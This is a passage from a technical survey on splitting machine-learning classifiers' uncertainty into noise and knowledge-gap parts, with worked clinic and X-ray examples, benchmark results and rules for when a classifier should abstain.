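Suppose the clinic's engineer could have drawn either of two equally likely training sets, one leading to an output of 0.8 and the other to 0.6. The centre p̄ of these outputs is 0.710. For a patient with long-standing diabetes, the expected loss of 0.457 nats consists of 0.325 nats of entropy, 0.107 of bias and 0.025 of variance. An ensemble of the two models would have a mutual information of 0.024 nats, which is close to the variance but does not include the bias.

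Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias and the variance further:

- Approximation error is the extra loss of b compared with p*, averaged over the population. This is model uncertainty in the terminology used here.
- Estimation bias, the shared systematic error described earlier, is the extra loss of p̄ compared with b.
- Data variance is the variation in predictions between training sets.
- Procedural variance is the variation between training runs on the same data, for example because of different starting weights.

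Estimation bias counts as epistemic uncertainty here, though it is sometimes grouped with approximation error under "model uncertainty". The bias is negative when the average prediction p̄ is better than the best model in the class. For example, if the class contains only decision trees with a single split, p̄ may correspond to a larger tree that outperforms them all.

### A ten-member ensemble and its reference

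Jiménez and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested these ideas on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. They generated data from

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with a noise variance of x⁴

The curve oscillates rapidly with tiny noise at small x and is smooth with strong noise at large x. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and predicted both a mean and a noise variance. The usual estimates came from a deep ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset. For comparison, the researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, using different starting weights. The spread of the predictions from these 200 networks, which the researchers call the reference distribution, includes both data and procedural variance.

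The ensemble overestimated the noise in the region where the curve oscillates, as described earlier, and the training loss explains why. For a predicted mean f̂ and noise variance s², the loss is

(y − f̂)² / (2s²) + ½ ln s²

The average loss is lowest when the predicted variance s² equals the true noise variance plus (f − f̂)², where f is the true curve and f̂ is the network's prediction. At x = 0.2 the noise variance is 0.0016. If the network misses the curve there by 0.5, the loss-minimizing s² is 0.2516, about 157 times the true noise variance.

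With 100 training examples, the ensemble's epistemic variance averaged 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the reference. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147, which implies an average squared bias of at least 0.022, about three times its epistemic variance. With 500 examples, the ensemble's variance fell to 0.004 and its bias to 0.100. When the researchers removed data variance from the reference, it was much closer to the ensemble's estimate, which supports their claim that a deep ensemble measures mainly procedural variance.

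The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but their results do not support this for every method. With 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an average variance of 2.131, about 50 times the reference value. They attribute such high values to the Bayesian methods' failure to learn the curve from so little data.

They also split 1.2 million training trips from New York taxi records into 100 subsets and trained five networks on each. The ensemble again underestimated the reference variance for most test trips, and its noise estimates were less accurate where the bias was high. However, the "true" noise in this test was the average estimate of five networks trained on all the data, so any error those networks shared would also have counted as noise.

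### What carries over to classifiers

All of these experiments use regression, but the identity for the expected loss also applies to classification. So does the argument that models with the same systematic error can agree with each other.

In the regression experiment, bias could only add to the estimated noise, but a classifier's noise estimate can be too high or too low. In the clinic example, the two models with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 have an average entropy of 0.587 nats for every patient. This is far above the true 0.325 nats for long-standing diabetes, but below the true 0.693 nats for recent cases. For a single calibrated classifier, the estimate averaged over the population is never too low, and it exceeds the true average noise by exactly the grouping loss. An overconfident classifier can underestimate the noise even on average.

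One cause of misspecification in regression has no direct counterpart in classification. Kato and colleagues describe a car at a fork in the road, where steering either left or right is correct. A model that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution predicts the average of the two directions and steers between the lanes. A classifier with the classes "left" and "right" can represent the situation exactly by assigning each a probability of 0.5. Class probabilities can describe any label distribution at a single input, so a classifier can be misspecified only in how it lets those probabilities change from input to input.

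### Large networks and limited data

The main objection is that modern networks can represent almost any function. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that for such methods, model uncertainty "essentially disappears", although uncertainty about which function is right remains. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the approximation error vanishes for many kinds of deep network, but argue that estimation bias does not, because learning from finite data requires regularisation. Regularisation also makes networks vary less between training sets, so it can increase the error while reducing the disagreement between them.

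We can test this reply by giving the clinic's engineer a class with a separate probability for each group, which contains the truth. Suppose regularisation has the same effect as adding five imaginary healthy patients and five imaginary diseased ones to each group. For patients with long-standing diabetes, whose true frequency is 0.9, the results are:

| Real patients in the group | Average output | Bias | Standard deviation between training sets |
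|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.864 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.896 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

With ten patients, the average output is as wrong as that of the restricted class, and the bias is more than four times the standard deviation. With 1,000 patients, the bias hardly matters. The reply is therefore strong only when data are scarce, because estimation bias, unlike approximation error, shrinks as the data grow. The regression experiment showed the same decline.

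Kato and colleagues add that theorems about what networks can represent do not guarantee that training finds the right function, and that the network may need an exponential number of units. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that early stopping and the training algorithm also limit which functions a network can reach. In practice, a large network may behave as if it belonged to a smaller class, and new examples from a region where it performs poorly may let it fit that region.

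### Finding the error from outside

Testing a classifier on labels it was not trained on can reveal errors that its predictions alone do not show. Suppose the clinic tests the output of 0.7 on 200 new patients with long-standing diabetes. The model predicts about 140 cases of disease, with a standard deviation of 6.5, but about 180 patients have it. This check requires independent labels but no estimate of the noise. However, someone has to think of grouping the patients by how long they have had diabetes, because 70% of all patients have the disease and the output looks correct when they are tested together.

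An engineer can also compare the classifier with one from a richer class. On held-out patients, a well-trained model with a separate probability for each group would have an average loss of 0.509 nats, compared with 0.611 for the restricted model. Both models are scored on the same labels, so the noise cancels in the difference of 0.102 nats, and the engineer does not have to assume a noise level. With 200 patients, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.03 nats.

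A richer model that does no better is weaker evidence. It may have had too little data, or it may be unable to represent the same pattern. For example, adding the square of each switch's position to the logistic regression for the staircase light would change nothing, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Kato and colleagues suggest enlarging the class in steps, so that each class contains the previous one and its best model is at least as good. But the variance tends to rise with each step, and they say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the two kinds of error separately in practice.

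Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), the method that Lahlou and colleagues propose, estimates the error for each input. An engineer records the classifier's loss on held-out examples and trains a second model, e(x), to predict that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the noise, a(x), gives

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

With log loss and perfect estimates, u(x) equals the whole regret, KL(p* ‖ p̂). It includes both model and epistemic uncertainty and does not separate them. The held-out examples are essential because the classifier's losses on its own training data are usually too low.

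Single labels are enough to learn e(x) because each one gives a direct sample of the loss, but they give no information about the width of Q. Estimating a(x) is harder, and Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations for it.

If the labels are known to have no noise, a(x) is zero. For the staircase light, the predicted loss of 0.693 nats would then correctly count as avoidable.

If the engineer can obtain several independent labels for the same input, their variance measures the noise. For K labels, multiplying the observed variance by K/(K − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the noise variance. In the clinic, the output of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.13 for long-standing diabetes. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.09 leaves 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)². This correction works for squared error, but no calculation from a fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of entropy,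 because the average of any such estimate is a polynomial in the class probabilities and entropy is not. Copying one clinician's grade several times would not provide independent labels, and the noise would appear to be zero.

If the noise is unknown, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and use the expected loss as an upper bound on the regret. They recommend this for ranking inputs when there is no reason to think the noise varies much between them. In the clinic, the noise does vary. Recent cases have a higher expected loss (0.780 nats compared with 0.441), but less of it is avoidable (0.087 compared with 0.116). An engineer who ranked the groups by expected loss would try to improve predictions for recent cases first, even though the other group has more room for improvement.

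Taking a(x) from the classifier would bring back the original problem. A predicted probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.611 nats, so u(x) would be −0.170 for patients with long-standing diabetes, even though regret cannot be negative. The second model, e(x), can also have the wrong form. If it could not depend on the duration of diabetes, it would predict a loss of 0.611 nats for everyone, and subtracting the same entropy would give an estimated error of zero.

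## How well the decompositions work in tests

To test a decomposition, researchers compare each estimated part with a correct value. For aleatoric uncertainty, the correct value is the entropy of p*. A dataset with one label per input does not provide this value, so several groups have used images that many people labelled. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to check because it depends on the learner as well as the image. Researchers test it indirectly by measuring a classifier's error, changing the amount of training data or giving it unfamiliar inputs.

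### Images with many labels

CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 40 of 50 people call a blurred animal a cat and 10 call it a dog, the estimated label distribution is 0.8 "cat" and 0.2 "dog", with an entropy of 0.722 bits. ImageNet-ReaL also has labels from several people for ImageNet images.

Disagreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of label noise, partly because entropy estimated from a few votes is too low on average. If each annotator is equally likely to choose either of two labels, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the estimate averages 0.69 bits with three votes, 0.92 with ten and 0.99 with fifty.

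The annotators' opinions may also differ from the labels that the classifier has to predict. Suppose a network predicts whether a biopsy will find cancer. Ten doctors might all call a scan healthy although 20% of patients with such scans have cancer. Their opinions would have zero entropy, while the noise is 0.722 bits. Inexperienced annotators might instead disagree about a bird that any expert would recognise. Disagreement is an exact measure of noise only if the classifier has to predict a randomly chosen annotator's answer and there are enough annotators.

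### What a second label reveals

A dataset with several labels per input can also help to train a classifier, because one label per input fixes only the mean of Q. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose it gives a large group of scans a probability of 0.5. Perhaps every scan in the group is ambiguous, or perhaps half clearly need a cast, half clearly do not, and the model can't tell them apart. With one label per scan, half of the labels are "cast" in both cases. Labels from two independent doctors reveal the difference:

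| The two labels | All scans ambiguous | All scans clear | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% | 40% |

If θ is the true probability of "cast" for a scan and m is its average over the group, the chance that both labels are "cast" is

E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ)

In the mixture, Var(θ) is therefore 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The average noise, E[θ(1 − θ)], is half the rate of disagreement, or 0.1. The two parts add up to the total variance of 0.25, and neither requires an estimate from the model.

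The calculation assumes that the labels for each scan are independent of each other. If the second doctor copied the first, ambiguous scans would look clear. Some outcomes also happen only once, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, so nobody can collect a second independent label for whether a particular patient recovered.

### Teaching a network to predict pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this calculation into a training method. The network is trained on two labels for each image and learns to predict the pair. With ten classes, it outputs 100 probabilities, one for each ordered pair. The method then compares the network's prediction of a label with its prediction after seeing another person's label, which the paper likens to a student copying an answer. A network that already knows the label distribution, the expert in this analogy, gains nothing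 from seeing the other label.

For a label y, the estimated epistemic variance is

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y second | y first) − p(y)]

In the mixture of X-rays, a first label of "cast" raises the probability of a second "cast" label from 0.5 to 0.8. The variance, V, is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, as before. The trained network can calculate V for a new X-ray without any labels, because the calculation only assumes that the first label was "cast".

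Johnson and colleagues prove that, if the pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over inputs that the network treats alike. V therefore limits how many predictions can be far off. If V is 0.0005, for example, at least 95% of these inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction.

The gap includes errors caused by using the wrong kind of model. In the staircase example, two records with the same switch positions always have the same label. A linear model could not use the positions to predict whether the light was on, but it could learn that the two labels always match. It would give "on, on" and "off, off" a probability of 0.5 each, so V would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the whole variance. An ensemble of logistic regressions attributes almost all of the same uncertainty to noise. However, V does not show whether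 the engineer needs a different model or more data.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, where the task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. They first trained the networks on a version of the CIFAR-10 training images with three labels each, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning and the other half for testing. The competing methods received the same pairs of labels as separate examples. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels of the images.

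The table compares the estimated epistemic variance with the actual squared error, summed over the classes. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions.

| Method | CIFAR-10H: estimated | CIFAR-10H: actual | Harder task: estimated | Harder task: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
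| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimate of epistemic uncertainty did not change. The pair predictors' estimates rose with the error. On the standard task, the calibration error of the variance estimates was 0.039 for the ensemble, 0.018 for the ordinary pair predictor and 0.009 for the SNGP version. The pair predictors were about as accurate as ordinary networks of the same type.

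These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the pair predictions might not remain calibrated if a hospital bought a new camera. The networks also sometimes overfitted the small dataset and gave negative variances, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to all of Q. A classifier is higher-order calibrated if, across all inputs for which it outputs the same Q, the true label distributions are spread out exactly as Q describes. In the X-ray example, it should output a narrow Q at 0.5 for ambiguous scans, and a Q with half its weight on 0 and half on 1 for clear scans it cannot tell apart.

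In the usual entropy split, the conditional entropy then provably equals the average true noise of the inputs that share this Q. The mutual information equals the average divergence of their true label distributions from the group's mean, which is the grouping loss described earlier. The proof makes no assumptions about p*, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantees require the model class to contain p*.

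The guarantee applies to averages, so the noise for any one scan may be very different from the average. As with ordinary calibration, a useless classifier can also be higher-order calibrated. A program that gave every scan the same Q would meet the definition if that Q matched the variation over the whole population. Its epistemic uncertainty would reflect the fact that it does not use the scans, however much data it had.

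Nobody observes the true distributions directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker condition that uses k independent labels per input. Two labels are enough to split the variance, but not the entropy. Suppose half the scans in one group have a true probability of 0.113 and half have 0.887. In another group, 30% of scans have a probability of 0, 40% have 0.5 and 30% have 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.15, so they produce the same pairs of labels with the same frequencies. But their average noise, measured as entropy, is 0.508 bits in the first group and 0.4 bits in the second.

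Even three labels per scan would not distinguish these groups, because both are symmetric around 0.5. With four labels, all four would be "cast" for 31.0% of scans in the first group and 32.5% in the second, so an engineer would need many scans to notice the difference. With k labels per example, the error of the approximation shrinks as 1/√k. But the number of examples one of the procedures needs grows with the number of classes raised to the power k, which for ten classes is 100 when k is 2 and 10,000 when k is 4.

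### Changing the amount of data and noise

Most classifiers still learn from one label per example. Their decompositions can be tested by changing one source of uncertainty and checking whether the corresponding estimate responds. Wimmer and colleagues did this with deep ensembles of ten networks and with Laplace approximations, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images and averaged the results over three runs.

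The epistemic estimate was expected to fall as the data grew, and the aleatoric estimate to approach a constant value from below. The epistemic estimate generally fell, but it was often low even for classifiers that had seen few images and predicted poorly. The aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset. This pattern resembles the earlier example of a learner with a flat prior, whose conditional entropy starts at 0.721 bits even if the labels contain almost no noise.

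Wimmer and colleagues then added noise in several ways, including lowering the resolution of the images. At 10% of the original resolution, an image had only 3 × 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose, while the epistemic estimate usually stayed low and almost constant. With the Laplace approximation on MNIST, however, the epistemic estimate rose at the lowest resolutions and the aleatoric estimate stayed small.

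They also trained classifiers on images of rectangles and tested them on irregular polygons. Both methods gave higher uncertainty for these unfamiliar shapes. The Laplace approximation assigned nearly all of the increase to the epistemic part, but the ensemble raised both parts. A hospital that changed its approximation method could therefore see a different split for the same image.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that some of these ways of adding noise may also create epistemic uncertainty. They changed only two things, the number of training examples and the share of labels that they randomly replaced. Each estimate should respond to its own source, which they call consistency, and should not respond to the other source, which they call orthogonality.

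Their uncertainty disentanglement error combines the two requirements:

error = ¼ × [(1 − r(A, noise)) + (1 − r(E, scarcity)) + |r(A, scarcity)| + |r(E, noise)|]

A and E are the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Each r is the correlation between an estimate and the classifier's error rate as the researchers vary either the label noise or the amount of data. A perfect split scores 0. A program that reported total uncertainty as both parts would pass any test that checked only consistency, but all four of its correlations could be 1, which gives a score of 0.5.

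De Jong and colleagues tested four methods on small photographs, pictures of clothes, measurements of wine and recordings of brain activity. With the entropy split, the average score was 0.434 for deep ensembles and 0.460 for dropout. Flipout, which samples a layer's weights from a learned distribution, had the best average, 0.363. All three are better than 0.5, but far from 0. Another split, which estimates noise as a variance in the scores before softmax, did worse, with averages between 0.507 and 0.729.

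For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate met both requirements. Its correlation with error was 0.974 when data became scarce, and its absolute correlation was only 0.015 when labels became noisy. The aleatoric estimate failed because, although its correlation with error was 0.999 when labels became noisy, its absolute correlation was also high, at 0.947, when only the amount of data changed.

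On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall. The training schedules may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there were fewer images, to avoid underfitting. The extra passes probably give a network more chance to memorise individual labels, which would push its probabilities towards 0 and 1 and make the estimated noise too low.

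The requirement that label noise leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged is also debatable, because whether it should depends on how one measures that uncertainty. Suppose a doctor with a flat prior sees 100 photographs with the same features. If 90 show disease, the standard deviation of the doctor's belief about the frequency of disease is about 0.03. If 70 do, it is about 0.045, because noisier labels make the frequency harder to estimate. The mutual information is about 0.007 bits in both cases.

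### The effect of pretraining

Many engineers adapt a network already trained on another task, but De Jong and colleagues found that this made the split much worse. An ensemble of three networks adapted from the same ImageNet weights to CIFAR-10 scored 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch (lower is better). Reporting the total uncertainty as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate could score better than the adapted ensemble. The adapted ensemble's epistemic estimates were also much smaller, perhaps because all three networks started from the same weights.

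Toure and Stephens found a similar effect when they randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of training labels. In a Bayesian neural network for CIFAR-10 whose layers they trained together, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in conditional entropy. When they placed a Bayesian layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network, the change was between 0.74% and 1.83%. In that second setup, mutual information and conditional entropy moved almost together, even though only the label noise had changed.

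### Whether correlated estimates mean failure

The largest test of this kind, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), instead compared the two estimates with each other. It covered nineteen methods, eighteen of them on ImageNet. The researchers started every method from the same type of pretrained network, trained it for 50 more passes through the data and repeated this with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a Q, so the researchers could split their entropy into two parts.

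Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. An engineer who selected the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty would have selected many of the same images by choosing those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the formulas do not separate the two sources.

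The researchers considered whether the data made this result inevitable. Ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, so networks have less experience with them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be higher for them. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers compared the annotators' entropy with the models' epistemic estimates and found correlations of at most 0.45. But errors in the models' estimates could hide a stronger relationship between the true quantities.

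The researchers also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images but had no correlation with the annotators' disagreement, so they suggest combining separate estimators. However, they had trained the method on corruptions of the same severity as the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one step more severe. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also measures how close an image's features are to the training data, was the worst at detecting corrupted images.

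Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to testing a decomposition by whether its aleatoric and epistemic estimates are correlated. If a classifier makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, and accurate estimates of them should be too. They measured the correlation between the noise in the annotators' labels and the classifiers' regret relative to those labels, and found 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on DCIC, a collection of datasets with repeated labels for subjects such as plankton and microscope images. De Jong and colleagues make the same argument in general form.

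The two parts can be highly correlated just because some images are harder than others. Suppose half of the images are easy and half are hard, and both parts are higher for every hard image than for any easy one. Even if the parts are unrelated within each half, their overall rank correlation is 0.75, which is close to the lowest value that Mucsányi and colleagues found.

Some of the 0.87 correlation may come from a difference between the training labels and the reference. The networks for CIFAR-10H learned from one label per image, while the reference came from about fifty people. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. Its regret is close to zero if nearly all the annotators say "cat", but 2.33 bits if half of them say "dog". A network that learned to be confident about every image would therefore have high regret on the images where people disagree.

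The objection shows that a high correlation doesn't prove the methods fail, but it doesn't show that they succeed. The correlation can be high because a method correctly separates sources that are correlated, or because it separates nothing and both estimates are copies of the total uncertainty, which gives a correlation of 1. A low correlation doesn't prove success either, because two lists of random numbers also have a correlation near zero. The experiments that change one source at a time are more informative, and in those the aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of data.

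### Ambiguous faces and damaged photographs

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested each part of the decomposition against a separate external signal. They trained an ensemble of five networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces from FERPlus, a dataset in which ten people voted on each photograph. They compared the uncertainty estimates with the annotators' disagreement, and then tested whether the estimates could detect photographs damaged by noise, blur or other corruptions.

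Both estimates followed the annotators' disagreement, with rank correlations of 0.657 for the aleatoric part and 0.586 for the epistemic part. The researchers measured detection of damaged photographs by AUROC, the chance that a random damaged photograph scores higher than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The epistemic part averaged 0.599 and the aleatoric part 0.587. Each part was better at its own task, but the advantage was small, especially for damaged photographs.

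The epistemic part did better on larger changes. Its AUROC averaged 0.699 for the most severe corruptions, compared with 0.663 for a single network's confidence, and was 0.754 for 176 images that did not show faces. For faces from another dataset it was only 0.538, close to chance, although the ensemble's accuracy fell from 86% on FERPlus to about 71% on those faces. Inoshita and Ueno see this as a useful ability to ignore harmless changes, but the drop in accuracy matters to someone who relies on the predictions, unless it comes mainly from differences in how the two datasets were labelled.

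They then used the split to route photographs. Their rule rejects images with high epistemic uncertainty and is meant to accept ambiguous faces, reporting the ambiguity. When the threshold was set to reject 70% of damaged photographs, the rule kept 18.0% of the ambiguous undamaged faces, compared with 9.8% for a rule based on a single confidence score. Rejecting 70% of all photographs at random would have kept 30% of them. Epistemic uncertainty was evidently so high for ambiguous faces that the rule rejected most of them along with the damaged photographs.

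### Language models as classifiers of answers

An ensemble of language models that classifies text can give the wrong weight to each part of the uncertainty. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with two constants fitted on held-out labels. One rescales every model's scores before softmax, and the other widens or narrows the differences between the models' scores.

Suppose two models give a class leads of 4 and 0 over its only rival, which correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.5, with an average of 0.741. Doubling each lead's distance from the mean of 2 gives leads of 6 and −2, and the average probability falls to 0.558. If both models gave the class a lead of 2, the same change would leave their prediction at 0.881. The second constant can therefore lower confidence mainly where the models disagree. On several text classification tasks, the method reduced log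 loss by up to 15% compared with leading calibration methods. This suggests that the usual balance between noise and disagreement is often wrong, although better predictions do not prove that the estimate of either one is accurate.

When a language model answers a question, we can treat each possible answer as a class and add up the probabilities of different wordings with the same meaning. A probability of 0.5 for "1918" might mean that the question has two acceptable answers, or that it has one and the model does not know which. Johnson and colleagues' method distinguishes these cases by comparing the probability of an answer y before and after the model sees an expert give it:

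C(y) = p(y) / p(y second | y first)

If half of experts say "the world war" ended in 1918 and the other half say 1945, a model that matches this split gives "1918" a probability of 0.5 both before and after it receives one expert's answer, so C is 1. If a different question has only one correct year and the model gives two years equal probability, it predicts that every other expert will agree with the first answer it receives. The probability of that year then rises from 0.5 to 1, so C is 0.5.

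The chance that a calibrated model generates an answer no expert would give is at most 1 − C on average. In the second example this limit is 0.5, and half of the model's answers would be wrong.

Johnson and colleagues tested this with a small language model of 19 million parameters that answered questions about the digits of π. A correct response could give the digit, spell it or say whether it was even, so many responses were possible even when the model had learned the digit. They trained the model on pairs of responses and generated 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit. Filtering out statements with unusual values of C left no more false ones than the other methods they tried, which included filtering by probability and grouping answers by meaning.

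The model was not perfectly calibrated. C should never exceed 1, but it sometimes did, and for a few malformed statements it reached 10,000 or more. The test also used artificial questions with a known distribution of correct responses. Developers of a general chatbot would need two independent answers to each question, which are expensive to collect from experts. Ahdritz and colleagues note that these answers are easier to obtain when a large model trains a smaller one, because the large model can answer the same question many times. The smaller model would then learn how uncertain it is about the large model's answers, which may be wrong.

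Without such pairs, a developer could measure the entropy of the model's answers instead. If a question has only one correct answer, there is no noise, so any spread in the model's probabilities indicates missing knowledge. Entropy can mislead when several answers are correct. With two equally common answers, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and no regret. A model that gives one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1 has a lower entropy, 0.469 bits, but a regret of 0.737 bits, so ranking by entropy would put the worse prediction first.

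## Which decisions need the parts and which need only the total

Suppose a hospital must either accept a classifier's diagnosis of each retinal photograph or send the photograph to a specialist at a fixed cost. To decide, it needs to know only the expected loss from accepting the diagnosis, regardless of whether that loss comes from noise, missing data or the wrong kind of model. Other choices, such as which photographs to label next, do depend on the source of the loss.

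### Answering or abstaining at a fixed cost

Chow published the best rule for this choice in 1970, and Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, restate it for any loss function. Let T(x) be the expected loss of the classifier's answer and ε the cost of abstaining. If C(x) is 1 when the classifier answers and 0 when it abstains, the overall cost is

average of [C(x) T(x) + (1 − C(x)) ε]

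Each input has its own term in the loss, so we can minimise the loss one input at a time. The classifier should answer if T(x) ≤ ε and abstain otherwise. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and using the specialist has a loss of 0.2, the hospital should accept diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.8.

The learner does not know p*, so it has to average the expected loss over Q. The result depends only on the mean of Q. The doctor with the belief Beta(500, 500) and the colleague with Beta(1, 1) both expect to be wrong half the time, so both should call the specialist. The same goes for someone who uses the logistic regression for the staircase light. The strongest defence of a single number is that this decision doesn't require knowing the source of uncertainty, which the mean of Q cannot identify.

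Sometimes the hospital needs the class probabilities instead of a confidence score. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and calling the specialist has a loss of 0.5. If p is the probability of disease, the expected losses are 10p for accepting "healthy", 1 − p for accepting "diseased" and 0.5 for calling the specialist. The hospital should accept "healthy" when p is below 0.05, accept "diseased" when p is above 0.5, and call the specialist in between. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore high enough to accept "diseased" but not "healthy", which needs a confidence above 0.95. The hospital can make this decision from p alone, without dividing the uncertainty into parts.

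A hospital might instead have a specialist who can read a fixed share of the photographs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that sending the photographs with the highest expected loss is the best policy on average, whatever the share. The measure of total uncertainty should therefore use the same loss as the hospital. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more likely to be wrong than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but it has lower entropy (1 bit compared with 1.371 bits). With only two classes, error probability and entropy rank predictions in the same order.

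When *probly* tested selective prediction on ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive with methods that represent epistemic uncertainty, and it consistently beat the evidential methods.

### Abstaining where knowledge is missing

The cost of abstaining may also vary between inputs. Suppose the specialist has only the same photograph and the true frequency of disease among such photographs. If that frequency is 0.5, the specialist will also be wrong half of the time, and the fee is wasted.

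Let A(x) be the specialist's expected loss, which is the lowest possible given the photograph. The classifier's regret, E(x), is its expected loss minus A(x). The hospital's total expected loss is A(x) + E(x) if it accepts the classifier's answer and A(x) + δ if it calls the specialist, where δ is the fee. A(x) cancels, so the hospital should call the specialist only if E(x) is greater than δ.

Franc and Paplham derive this rule for a Bayesian learner, which can calculate only its expected regret. They penalize an answer by its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best possible answer, and penalize abstaining by δ. Subtracting the best possible answer's loss does not change which answer the learner should give, so it gives the usual Bayesian one. It abstains when that answer's expected regret exceeds δ, which is where more data would have been expected to help.

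The expected regret is the loss-based epistemic measure described earlier, so with log loss it is the mutual information. With zero-one loss and two classes, it is

E[max(θ, 1 − θ)] − max(m, 1 − m)

where m is the mean of Q. This is 0.25 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.013 for Beta(500, 500). With a fee of 0.1, the inexperienced colleague should call the specialist, but the experienced doctor should answer despite being wrong half of the time. Franc and Paplham suggest that the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues, which mutual information violates, may not suit this task.

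In simulations where the true curve was a cubic polynomial and the learner knew the noise level, the rule gave the lowest regret on the inputs that the learner accepted, over 3,000 trials for each training set size. With few training examples, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total.

The model class contained the truth in these simulations, but it does not for the staircase light. There, Q has no width and the expected regret is zero, so the regret-based rule would accept every prediction, although half are wrong and a better model would make no mistakes. Chow's rule, which uses only the confidence score, would call for help at any cost below 0.5, so it is safer in this case.

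### Limits on both risk and regret

A hospital may want to limit both kinds of loss. Suppose that, among the photographs the classifier answers, the average loss (the risk) must be at most r and the average regret at most γ. Within those limits, the classifier should answer as many photographs as possible. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is to answer when

(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x) ≤ τ

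Here A is the true aleatoric part, E is the true regret, τ is a threshold, and λ is a weight between 1/2 and 1. The theorem assumes that the average risk and regret are finite and that ties have zero probability.

The weights come from putting a price on each limit, u for risk and v for regret. Answering a photograph adds 1 to the number answered, and it is worthwhile if

u(A + E − r) + v(E − γ) ≤ 1

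Collecting the terms gives a weight of u for A and u + v for E. Dividing by 2u + v makes the weights add up to 1, so λ = (u + v)/(2u + v). If the regret limit has no effect, v is zero and λ is 1/2, which gives a threshold on the total. If the risk limit has no effect, u is zero and λ is 1, so only the regret matters. The weight on E is never smaller than the weight on A because regret counts towards both limits and noise counts only towards the risk limit.

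Suppose one photograph has an aleatoric part of 0.30 and a regret of 0.02, while another has an aleatoric part of 0.05 and a regret of 0.20. Their scores depend on λ as follows:

| λ | Noisy photograph (0.30, 0.02) | Poorly learned photograph (0.05, 0.20) | Abstain first on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.125 | the noisy one |
| 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.140 | the poorly learned one |
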